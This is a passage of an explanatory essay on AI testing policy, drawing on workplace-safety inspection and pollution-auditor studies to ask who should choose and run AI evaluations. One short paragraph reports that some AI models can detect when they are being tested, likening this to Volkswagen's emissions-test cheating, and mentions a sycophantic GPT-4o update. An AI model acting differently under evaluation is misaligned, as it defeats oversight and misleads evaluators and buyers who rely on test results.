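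Some evidence comes from workplace safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a safety-management standard. Safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, as one would expect from Lane's argument. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

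Inspections provide stronger evidence, because California chose some workplaces for them at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found 9.4% fewer injuries at the inspected workplaces than at similar uninspected ones. These results make it plausible that AI standards and inspections could help, but faults in a neural network are much harder for inspectors to find than a missing guard on a machine.

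### Who should choose the tests, and who should run them?

Supporters of flexible frameworks argue that no single list of tests could suit a fruit scale, a cancer detector and a coding agent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told NIST that voluntary standards can keep up with rapid technical change. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, adds that organizations easily become good at completing an assessment without assessing the right risk. He and the NIST draft both cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being good when it becomes a target.

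Some AI models can detect when they are being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars notoriously did this with the official emissions test, and reduced pollution while the test was running.

The case for prescribed tests is that a company that chooses its own tests may leave out one it would fail. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. If every company must run the same tests, buyers can compare products and no company can quietly omit a poor result.

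Many people also want outsiders to run the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI on faith in institutions. Leading AI companies have promised to give outside evaluators access, but access isn't enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between insiders, who may have a conflict of interest, and outsiders, who may not get the data they need.

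Outside auditors aren't necessarily independent either. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a central fund and whose readings were sometimes rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

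This suggests that who pays and chooses the evaluator matters at least as much as whether the tests are standard. A regulator could assign evaluators and require every report to define failure, identify the version tested and state the uncertainty. The evaluators could choose tests that fit the system's use and keep some questions secret. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI institute similarly wants evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold details that could help attackers or end up in training data.
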